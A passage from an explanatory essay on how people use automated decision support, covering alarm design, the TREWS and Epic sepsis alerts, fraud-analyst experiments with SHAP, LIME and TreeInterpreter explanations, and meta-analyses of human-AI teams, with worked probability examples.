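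This doesn't conflict with the fighter pilots' slightly higher workload, because the plant's operators received hardly any evidence to read.

The most worrying result is that people with recommendations scored significantly lower on situation awareness, or how well they understood what was happening in the plant, when the researchers questioned them during the task. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups rated their own awareness about equally. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people with recommendations relied on the system too much, while those who worked through the full procedure learned more about the plant.

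That is plausible, but the groups were also questioned at different times. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group with recommendations answered immediately after specific actions, while the other groups answered at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. Someone who has just changed a valve setting may not yet know how the plant has responded, so the lower scores could come from the recommendations, the timing or both.

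### Was it the recommendation or the reason?

The experiment can't separate the effect of receiving a recommendation from the effect of seeing its basis, because the last group received the suspected cause together with the steps to take, and nobody received only one of them.

Operators using the system also received an earlier warning. Amazu and colleagues note that the system detects a fault early, and the reaction times count from the start of the fault instead of from the first alarm. Some of the 169 seconds saved on the pressure control fault may therefore come from knowing sooner that something was wrong. A light that came on at the same moment, without showing a cause or giving advice, might have saved many of those seconds.

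Separating these effects would take at least four groups: one with only the early warning, one with the warning and the cause, one with the warning and the steps, and one with everything. A further group could see the readings behind the diagnosis. Some recommendations would also have to be wrong, to test whether operators notice and reject them. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built their model for exactly the three faults in the test, so their experiment provides little evidence about this.

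The researchers' observations hint at the effect the missing reasons might have had. Several participants did not notice the suggestion straight away. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures and turned to the suggestions only when they were short of time. Some tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the suggestions.

At least some of that confusion was probably avoidable. The shortened procedure leaves out steps that the engine classes as unnecessary, but a person comparing it with the full version can't tell whether a step is missing because a reading has already made it redundant or because the engine has misdiagnosed the fault. A note such as "flow check skipped: the sensor already shows low flow" would give the operator the reason. Simple design faults also contributed, as when one participant shut the plant down by accident because the button for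 closing a window and the one for an emergency shutdown were both blue.

### Why people ignore alarms that are often false

An operator is more likely to ignore a recommendation if the alarms that came before it were mostly false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* points out that designers tend to accept too many false alarms to avoid missing real emergencies. Each such decision may be reasonable on its own, but together they produce so many false alarms that operators learn to treat most alarms as meaningless.

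Rare faults make the problem much worse. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants did a task first alone and then with one of two alarm systems that flagged faulty products. Half the products were faulty. The better system's alarms and all-clear signals were each right 90 per cent of the time, and the other system's 70 per cent. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is the distance in standard deviations between the evidence from faulty products and the evidence from sound ones. The systems had sensitivities of 2.6 and 1.05.

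If the better system were moved to a plant where only one inspection in a hundred involved a fault, it would catch 90 of the 100 faults in 10,000 inspections but also give 990 false alarms. Only 8 per cent of its alarms would be real, although the system would be as good as before. People who learn to trust it in a laboratory, where half the products are faulty, may therefore soon stop trusting it in a control room.

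Ignoring such alarms can be rational. If missing a fault is five times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, shutting down is the better choice only when the chance of a real fault is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. These alarms have an 8 per cent chance of being real. An operator who must either shut down for every alarm or ignore them all should therefore ignore them, but will then miss all 90 faults the system caught.

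A likelihood alarm makes the choice less crude by showing how probable the fault is. Suppose the system divides the same alarms into two levels, and the stronger evidence required for the high level is present in 50 of the faults and 50 of the false alarms:

| Alarm | Real | False | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single level | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| High likelihood | 50 | 50 | 50% |
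| Low likelihood | 40 | 940 | 4% |

An operator who has time to investigate 200 alarms will find about 17 faults by picking alarms at random from the single-level system, and about 54 by investigating all 100 high-likelihood alarms and then 100 of the others. The engine has the same evidence in both cases, so the improvement comes from showing the operator which alarms are strong and which are weak.

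The weakness of this design is that it gives 40 real faults a label that encourages operators to ignore them. If operators can't investigate the alarms, they may reject the real ones along with the false ones, as with the low-confidence advice about uninhabited vehicles.

Access to the data behind an alarm gives the operator a third choice. Take an unnecessary shutdown as a cost of 1 and a missed fault as a cost of 5, and suppose that checking the raw readings costs 0.1 and always reveals the truth. For the single-level alarm, the average costs are:

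- Ignore the alarm: 0.083 × 5 = 0.42
- Shut down: 0.917 × 1 = 0.92
- Check first: 0.10

Checking is now the best choice by far, even though 11 out of 12 checks find nothing wrong. It is still the best choice for the low-likelihood alarms, where ignoring has an expected cost of about 0.20. In general, if p is the probability that the alarm is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, a reliable check is worthwhile whenever it costs less than both p × M and (1 − p) × F. An operator who can check therefore has a good reason to attend to an alarm that it would otherwise be better to ignore.

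During an alarm flood, operators lose this choice again because they don't have time to check every alarm. If one check takes 30 seconds, checking 40 alarms takes 20 minutes, which is longer than participants had for the whole cooling fault. An engine that traces the 40 alarms to one suspected cause could reduce the work to a single check if the screen also shows which readings point to that cause. An operator who sees only the name of the fault still has to work out where to look.

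## Hospital sepsis alerts: what clinicians did with alarms in daily use

Unlike an operator in an alarm flood, a doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can usually go and look at the patient. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Needless treatment also does harm, because antibiotics have side effects and breed resistant bacteria, and the large volumes of fluid that guidelines call for can be dangerous for someone with a weak heart or failing kidneys. A hospital therefore can't set a very low alarm threshold and treat everyone above it.

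Hospitals have run sepsis alerts on hundreds of thousands of patients and recorded how clinicians responded. Unlike simulations, these records show what people do with alarms during ordinary work.

### What the Johns Hopkins system computes and shows

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which is a machine-learning model rather than a Bayesian network. They trained it on past hospital records to recognise the patterns that precede sepsis, and it calculates a risk score from a patient's record.

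Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, list the inputs to the TREWS sepsis alert as laboratory results, vital signs, clinical notes, and the patient's history of illnesses, procedures and medicines. Its designers deliberately left out antibiotics. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that used it as evidence would tend to raise alarms about infections the doctor already suspected.

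Before switching the system on at a hospital, the developers set the threshold so that the model would have detected 80 per cent of that hospital's past sepsis cases. This is simpler than estimating the harm from false alarms and missed cases, but it still implicitly weighs one against the other. The probability threshold that gives 80 per cent can differ between hospitals, which implies a different trade-off at each, although a missed case is presumably about as bad everywhere.

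When a patient's score passes the threshold, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. There is no pop-up, and the clinician can keep working without responding. Clicking the icon opens a page with the probabilities of sepsis and death, the factors behind the alert and the status of any sepsis treatment. The clinician can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on to a doctor.

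*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a page that lists the measurements the model used and stars the most important ones. The program chooses which to star by replacing each value in turn with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changes. This post-hoc explanation can miss redundant findings, as removing findings one at a time can, because the remaining findings may keep the predicted risk nearly the same.

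The stars also don't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk, because the program ranks the size of the change and ignores its sign. In an invented example, a patient has a risk of 0.30. Replacing a high lactate with the average lowers the risk to 0.12, while replacing an unusually slow pulse with the average raises it to 0.45. The lactate is a reason for the alarm and the pulse is a reason against it, but both could get a star. A doctor can probably tell which is which here, but it would be harder with a less familiar measurement.

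### How clinicians answered the alerts

Henry, Adams and colleagues examined two years of alerts at five hospitals. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters (visits or admissions), of which 9,805 involved sepsis by criteria the researchers applied to the records afterwards. It flagged 31,591 encounters, including 82 per cent of the sepsis cases. Clinicians entered a judgement on 89 per cent of the alerts, and within three hours on 73 per cent. Reported response rates for earlier systems were typically between 6 and 45 per cent.

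Clinicians confirmed 38 per cent of the alerts they judged. Combining the published figures shows how well they separated real cases from false alarms:

| Clinician's answer | Sepsis according to the records | No sepsis according to the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 5,400 | 5,300 |
| Not confirmed | 2,200 | 15,400 |

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 71 per cent of the patients who had it according to the records and in about a quarter of the others, so a confirmation had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. It raised the probability of sepsis from 27 per cent to about 51 per cent, which is useful but far from decisive.

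Some of those 5,300 patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need, but Henry and colleagues had no way to measure overprescription. The records are also an imperfect standard, because they count a patient as septic only if signs of organ damage appear. If prompt treatment prevented the damage, a doctor's correct confirmation would look like a mistake.

The 2,200 unconfirmed cases matter more for designing explanations. Clinicians dismissed 712 of the 2,463 alerts that they judged within three hours for septic patients who went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if it came in the evening or at night, or if the patient was younger, lacked the key symptoms or was severely ill in general. A good explanation of the evidence would be most valuable for patients without obvious symptoms. Clinicians could open a page of factors for these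 patients too, but they still dismissed many of the alerts.

Clinicians in the emergency department, and those who had recently answered another alert, were more likely to answer alerts promptly and less likely to dismiss a real case of sepsis. Practice with the system may have taught them to use it well, or people who liked the system from the start may have answered more alerts and believed more of them.

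### The difference in deaths

In a 2022 study, Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before anyone started antibiotics, they compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group after adjustment for the patients' condition (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1 points). Together with the relative reduction of 18.7 per cent, this implies that about 14.3 per cent of patients died with prompt confirmation and 17.6 per cent without it, or one death fewer for every 30 patients.

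Nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation at random, though, and doctors don't confirm at random. Suppose the alert has no effect at all. Of 1,000 invented patients, 700 have clear sepsis and 10 per cent of them die. The other 300 have another severe illness that masks the sepsis, and 30 per cent of them die. Doctors promptly confirm four in five of the clear cases but only two in three of the masked ones:

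| | Prompt confirmation | Deaths | No prompt confirmation | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear sepsis | 560 | 56 | 140 | 14 |
| Masked sepsis | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| All patients | 760 | 116 (15.3%) | 240 | 44 (18.3%) |

In this example, mortality is 3 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group, even though confirming alerts did not save any patients. The example is plausible because clinicians in the adoption study did dismiss more alerts on severely ill patients.

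Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented, which removes the part of this bias that the records capture. The adjustment can't account for what a doctor saw at the bedside and never wrote down, or for differences between well-staffed and overstretched wards. Some of the benefit may well be real, because prompt confirmation in the adoption study was associated with antibiotic orders 1.85 hours earlier at the median, and earlier antibiotics are a plausible way to save lives. But doctors who already suspected sepsis would have confirmed the alert quickly, and would have ordered antibiotics quickly even without the system.

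Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it measures the difference between answering promptly and not doing so, rather than between having the system and not having it. It is even weaker evidence about the explanation, because every alert came with the same page of reasons. The page also let doctors order treatment and showed what remained to be done, and either feature could have sped up care even if no one read the starred measurements.

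Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022) quotes Suchi Saria, who led the work, as saying "we're seeing lives saved". Saria founded Bayesian Health, which has a licence agreement with the university, and both she and the university have a financial interest in the company.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a trial at one hospital in Thailand that randomly allocated groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care. Because the groups were randomised, this is much better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment than a non-randomised comparison would be. To test whether showing the reasons helps, a trial would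 also need a group whose clinicians received the alert without them.

### Trust from experience

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. None fully understood the machine learning behind it. Most couldn't say how it differed from the hospital's previous rule-based alert, and some wrongly believed that TREWS, too, only checked whether measurements had crossed set limits.

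This didn't stop clinicians from using the system. They said understanding its logic in an individual case would not change their decisions, which surprised the researchers. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients. Recommendations from colleagues and department heads also helped, as did studies of its accuracy and the chance to question the developers. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled his own.

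These clinicians said that understanding the calculation mattered less than experience. Reasons may still matter, though, because the clinicians strongly valued being able to examine the patient and verify an alert. After feedback from clinicians, the developers had made this easier by having the hospital's system wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alarm. The delay shortened the warning time, but it meant that a doctor who went to the bedside would find something wrong. A coastguard officer needs more from an explanation graph, because the officer can't walk over to the vessel to check.

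Another reason for caution is that clinicians had little time to explore the stars, so we can't tell from the interviews what a quicker explanation would have done. In the adoption study, Henry and colleagues suggest that showing an alert's context, so that it did not look like a black box, may have contributed to the high response rate. The interviewees had also stayed with the system and agreed to talk about it, and they were comparing it with an alert that one physician called "irritating".

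Clinicians also learn only a limited amount from experience. In the two years of the adoption study, 1,965 clinicians judged about 28,200 alerts, or 14 each on average, of which about 4 were real cases. Someone in a busy emergency department would have seen many more, and someone on a surgical ward perhaps only two or three. A clinician who dismisses an alert also may not hear what happens to the patient after the shift ends. When the researchers asked what would convince them to act before symptoms appeared, some clinicians said they would have to dismiss an alert and later learn that the patient had sepsis. A hospital could provide that experience by telling clinicians how their dismissed alerts turned out.

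Several interviewees expected some colleagues to stop assessing patients and let the tool decide. They also worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise treatment even where a doctor disagreed.

### A widely installed score that performed poorly

By the time of those interviews, hundreds of American hospitals were using a different sepsis score, the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 and supplied with its electronic records software. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis.

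They measured how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.63, but Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold the hospital used, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of patients without sepsis.

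An alert therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.33 / 0.17, or about 1.9, and raised the probability of sepsis only from 7 to 12 per cent. The corresponding ratio for TREWS in the adoption study is about 16, but the two studies used different hospitals and definitions of sepsis, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. The low ratio also makes it hard for clinicians to learn from experience. If 12 per cent of alerts are real, a clinician has a 28 per cent chance of seeing no real cases in ten alerts. At the TREWS hospitals, the chance was about 4 per cent.

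The researchers and Epic disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the researchers used criteria from American public health and insurance authorities, while Epic's definition relied on treatment and care. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

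The Epic model also used antibiotics as evidence. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's performance fell from 87 per cent to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These are probably AUC values, in which case 53 per cent is barely better than chance. A list of reasons could have exposed this flaw to anyone on the ward, since a doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" near the top would have realised that the alarm was partly based on the doctor's own decision.

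### Sepsis alerts in 2025 and 2026

These results are now dated. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the original. TREWS has spread less widely. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* (2025) describes it as widely used within the Johns Hopkins network.

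Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new Epic model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold at each one that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below follow from their figures:

| Health system | Threshold score | Patients with sepsis | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Flagged patients with sepsis |
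| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 15 | 20% |

A score of 30 would pass the threshold in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two sites, so a doctor who changes jobs has to relearn what the score means. Because sepsis is more common in Oregon, more of its alerts would also be correct, although an alert at MetroHealth provides evidence of sepsis that is three times as strong.

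These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count wasn't available yet, and excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. In Michigan this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases there, which is about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases.

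The model also produces a new score every 15 minutes, and each high score can set off another alert. Only 2 to 4 per cent of individual high scores came within the four hours before sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts and testing the model locally. They measured the model's accuracy, but not whether patients did better or clinicians understood the alerts.

How much clinicians use such alerts still varies widely. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic alerts in 2023. It attributes much of the contrast with TREWS to the fact that nurses and doctors helped design TREWS from early on, but says the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause.

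### The case for Bayesian networks

Agard, Roman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a Bayesian network could do better, because its reasoning resembles a doctor's and it handles missing data naturally. In their illustration, a patient starts with a 15 per cent probability of sepsis. A fever and a high lactate raise this to 79 per cent while two blood tests are still outstanding. When both come back abnormal an hour later, the probability rises to 96 per cent. These changes imply a combined likelihood ratio of about 21 for the first pair of findings and about 6 for the second.

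They add that doctors can help draw the network and check its arrows, and that a doctor who may be held liable for a decision needs to know at least some of the reasons for the advice. They also argue that a network can distinguish sepsis from other causes of the same signs. For example, steroid treatment can raise the white cell count without infection. But the network in their illustration has no variable for steroids, so it would still count the high white cell count as evidence of sepsis.

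Some of their comparisons with existing systems are wrong. They write that TREWS cannot work with missing data and gives a diagnosis without any uncertainty, but its developers describe a method for handling missing data and a page that shows probabilities. They also describe the 2022 mortality study as a trial that found an absolute reduction of 18 per cent in the risk of death. The relative reduction was 18.7 per cent, and the absolute reduction was 3.3 percentage points. If the absolute reduction had been 18 points, almost nobody in the promptly confirmed group would have died.

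The evidence that Bayesian networks detect sepsis accurately comes mostly from past records. The strongest example Agard and colleagues cite is SepsisFinder, which reached an AUC of 0.95 on 55,655 hospital admissions outside intensive care. An ordinary machine-learning model reached 0.949 on the same task. The network apparently lost no accuracy by being easier to explain, so its advantage over the ordinary model depends on whether clinicians make better decisions when they see why it raised an alarm, which the AUC doesn't measure.

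TREAT, a Bayesian network from the 2000s, was tested in a large trial on hospital wards, though its task was to recommend antibiotics rather than detect sepsis. It modelled how infections, bacteria and antibiotics are related. The trial randomised wards and included 2,326 patients. On the wards with TREAT, 73 per cent of patients received an appropriate initial antibiotic, compared with 64 per cent on the other wards. This is good evidence that doctors with access to a probabilistic engine can choose treatments better. But TREAT advised on patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection, and the trial did not compare its advice with and without reasons.

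Agard and colleagues acknowledge that few of these networks have become working clinical tools and call for prospective studies. They do not settle which kind of display would convince clinicians or how high the probability of sepsis should be before anyone acts.

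## Card-fraud review: scores with and without explanations

An online retailer can decide in advance how high a probability must be before anyone acts. One large merchant, unnamed in the research, gives every card payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves orders that score below 500, which make up 82 per cent of the total, and rejects those above 617. Fraud analysts review the rest, using the addresses, the device, the goods and the card's history. The merchant can lose a sale and perhaps a customer if it rejects a legitimate order, and it loses the goods and pays the card processor a surcharge if it approves a fraudulent one.

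The score comes from a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a program chose because they separated fraudulent from honest orders in past data. An analyst could follow a single tree, but not a whole forest that uses 111 features (the model's inputs). The forest has no hypotheses such as "someone has taken over this account", so it has no explanation graph to extract. The reasons have to come from a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces from the finished model.

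### Dividing a score among its inputs

A common method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference between this order's score and the average score.

Take an invented order with three features: a new device, an unfamiliar shipping address and an old account. To find the model's output when it knows only some of them, SHAP averages over possible values of the others. Suppose this gives the following probabilities of fraud:

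| Features the model knows | Probability of fraud |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| New device | 20% |
| Unfamiliar address | 20% |
| Old account | 4% |
| New device, unfamiliar address | 60% |
| New device, old account | 10% |
| Unfamiliar address, old account | 10% |
| All three | 40% |

Adding the new device first raises the probability by 10 points, from 10 to 20 per cent. Adding it after the address raises the probability by 40 points, from 20 to 60 per cent. The three features can be added in six orders, in which the device contributes 10, 10, 40, 6, 30 and 30 points. The device's share is the average of these, 21 points. The address also gets 21 points and the old account gets −12, so the starting value and the three shares add up to the final probability of 40 per cent (10 + 21 + 21 − 12 = 40).

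For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v is the model's average output when it knows only those features. With 111 features there are far too many sets to try, but a version called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate the shares quickly.

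Averaging over the orders solves a problem from the smuggling example, where the signal gap was worth 2 or 45 percentage points depending on whether it was counted before or after the meeting. SHAP would give the gap 24 points and the meeting 26.

The shares are still easy to misread. If the customer says she has just bought a new phone, the analyst might subtract the device's 21 points from 40 and get 19 per cent. But with the device left out, the model's probability of fraud falls to 10 per cent. The device and the address are suspicious mainly in combination, and SHAP splits their joint effect into two bars. The factor arguments described earlier would have kept such findings together.

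A more basic difference from a Bayesian network is that a SHAP share describes the classifier rather than the events being classified. A coastguard officer can dispute a network's arrow from smuggling to a meeting at sea because it is a claim about ships. An analyst who sees that the browser's language added 8 points may find this odd, but can't tell from the share whether the model has learned a real pattern or an accident of past data. The shares also don't distinguish a stolen card from a hijacked account, although the analyst might want to check different things in each case.

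### A test with half the orders fraudulent

Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested such explanations in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) on three professional fraud analysts who used the merchant's system. The analysts judged 1,300 real orders from the review band and could only approve or decline them. They first saw only the order data, then also the score, and finally also an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

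The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the order. TreeInterpreter follows the order down each tree and measures how much each question changes the prediction.

| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
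| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The methods also gave different reasons for the same score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 per cent of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 per cent. One feature appeared in about nine out of ten LIME explanations, so the analysts can't have learned much from it about any single order.

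Jesus and colleagues selected the orders so that exactly half were fraudulent, compared with about 15 per cent in the merchant's real review band. This difference may explain why the score did harm. With the score on screen, the analysts caught only a quarter of the fraud. If the model correctly gives an order a 15 per cent probability of fraud under normal conditions, a similar order in the balanced sample has a 50 per cent probability, because the selection multiplies the odds by 5.7. An analyst who trusted the score would therefore have approved too many orders.

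### The same analysts under working conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and a fraud rate of 15 per cent in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The analysts could now also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They judged 500 orders in each of seven conditions. Two of these were placebos, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the internet address.

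The follow-up also measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, instead of accuracy. An honest order of $100 is worth $400 to the merchant, because the customer is expected to spend another $300 later. Wrongly declining it loses $80 on average, because the merchant has a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing the future business. Approving a fraudulent order of $100 costs $300. (The published formula has the wrong sign for this cost, so it would count missed fraud as a gain.) The merchant should therefore decline an order when the probability of fraud is above 80 / 380, or 0.21, according to the formula for alarm thresholds.

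| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
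| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations made them slower again and had no significant effect on accuracy or lost revenue. Real explanations did no better than the placebos.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. Someone who approved every order would be right 85 per cent of the time, a higher accuracy than in any of the seven conditions, but would lose about 13 per cent of the revenue if fraudulent and honest orders had the same average value. LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss. The balanced sample, by contrast, gave analysts a different task from the one they had learned. An analyst who couldn't tell fraudulent orders from honest ones should have declined them all, because a 0.5 probability of fraud is far above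 the 0.21 threshold.

The experiments differ somewhat less than the follow-up suggests. The follow-up describes the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it wasn't. The clearest reversal is in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other.

Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that senior staff take ten minutes over each escalated order and always get it right. If the averages in the table include those ten minutes, as the paper's discussion implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations.

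Both experiments ran the stages in a fixed order, so some of the speed analysts gained with the score may have come from practice. Practice can't explain why they slowed down when explanations appeared, though novelty might. The experiment could also have missed real harm, because each condition had only about 75 fraudulent orders, too few to show reliably whether a drop from 49 to 38 per cent in the fraud caught was due to chance.

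The analysts felt more certain with explanations. They were certain of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME, even though LIME was the condition with the largest loss. They rated the placebo explanations as poor information, so they could tell meaningful explanations from meaningless ones, but this made no visible difference to their results.

### Why a good reason can sell a wrong conclusion

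An order from an honest customer who has moved house and bought a new phone looks much like a thief's order. If the model flags it, the explanation will correctly list a new device and an unfamiliar address. False alarms tend to happen where the evidence is misleading, so the evidence listed for a false alarm can look as convincing as the evidence listed for a real fraud. An analyst persuaded by the list may stop looking for an innocent reason.

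The resulting overreliance can go unnoticed because accuracy may improve. Suppose a system's yes-or-no advice is right 75 per cent of the time, and an operator follows 70 per cent of it, whether right or wrong. The operator's accuracy is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60 per cent. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90 per cent, accuracy rises to 70 per cent, but the operator is no better at spotting bad advice and now accepts 90 per cent of it. If accepting bad advice carries a loss of 4 and rejecting good advice a loss of 1, the average loss rises from 0.925 to 0.975. The operator also remains less accurate than the system alone.

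This pattern fits earlier research. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues) notes that previous studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the human-AI team. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore ran experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants. According to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), the AI's explanations made participants more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

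Wrong advice can mislead people even without a persuasive reason. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors who saw only the AI's label chose wrongly in 66 per cent of the cases where the label was wrong, and people recruited online did so in about 76 per cent. Both groups did better on these cases without any AI suggestion. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on overreliance.

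People can also trust an AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a correct answer, but gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time. They trusted different features of an explanation from the ones that predicted whether the AI was right.

### What the meta-analysis found, and the replies

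*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Neither showing the AI's explanations nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, an AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55 per cent on the reviews alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to leave the decision to the AI. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are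 also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The result on explanations is an average over very different displays and tasks, so some explanations may still help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that participants in most of the experiments had no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out whether they had been right. In their reanalysis, explanations without such feedback were associated with clear losses compared with the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.3, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

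The idea is plausible, since nobody can learn which reasons to distrust without seeing how cases turn out. The evidence for it is weaker, because no experiment in the set varied only the feedback. The idea is relevant to the fraud analysts, who normally hear about their mistakes but were not told about them during the experiment.

The original team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). But this comparison is exploratory, and people would show the same gain if they merely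 accepted more advice from a stronger AI.

### Reasons that are easy to check

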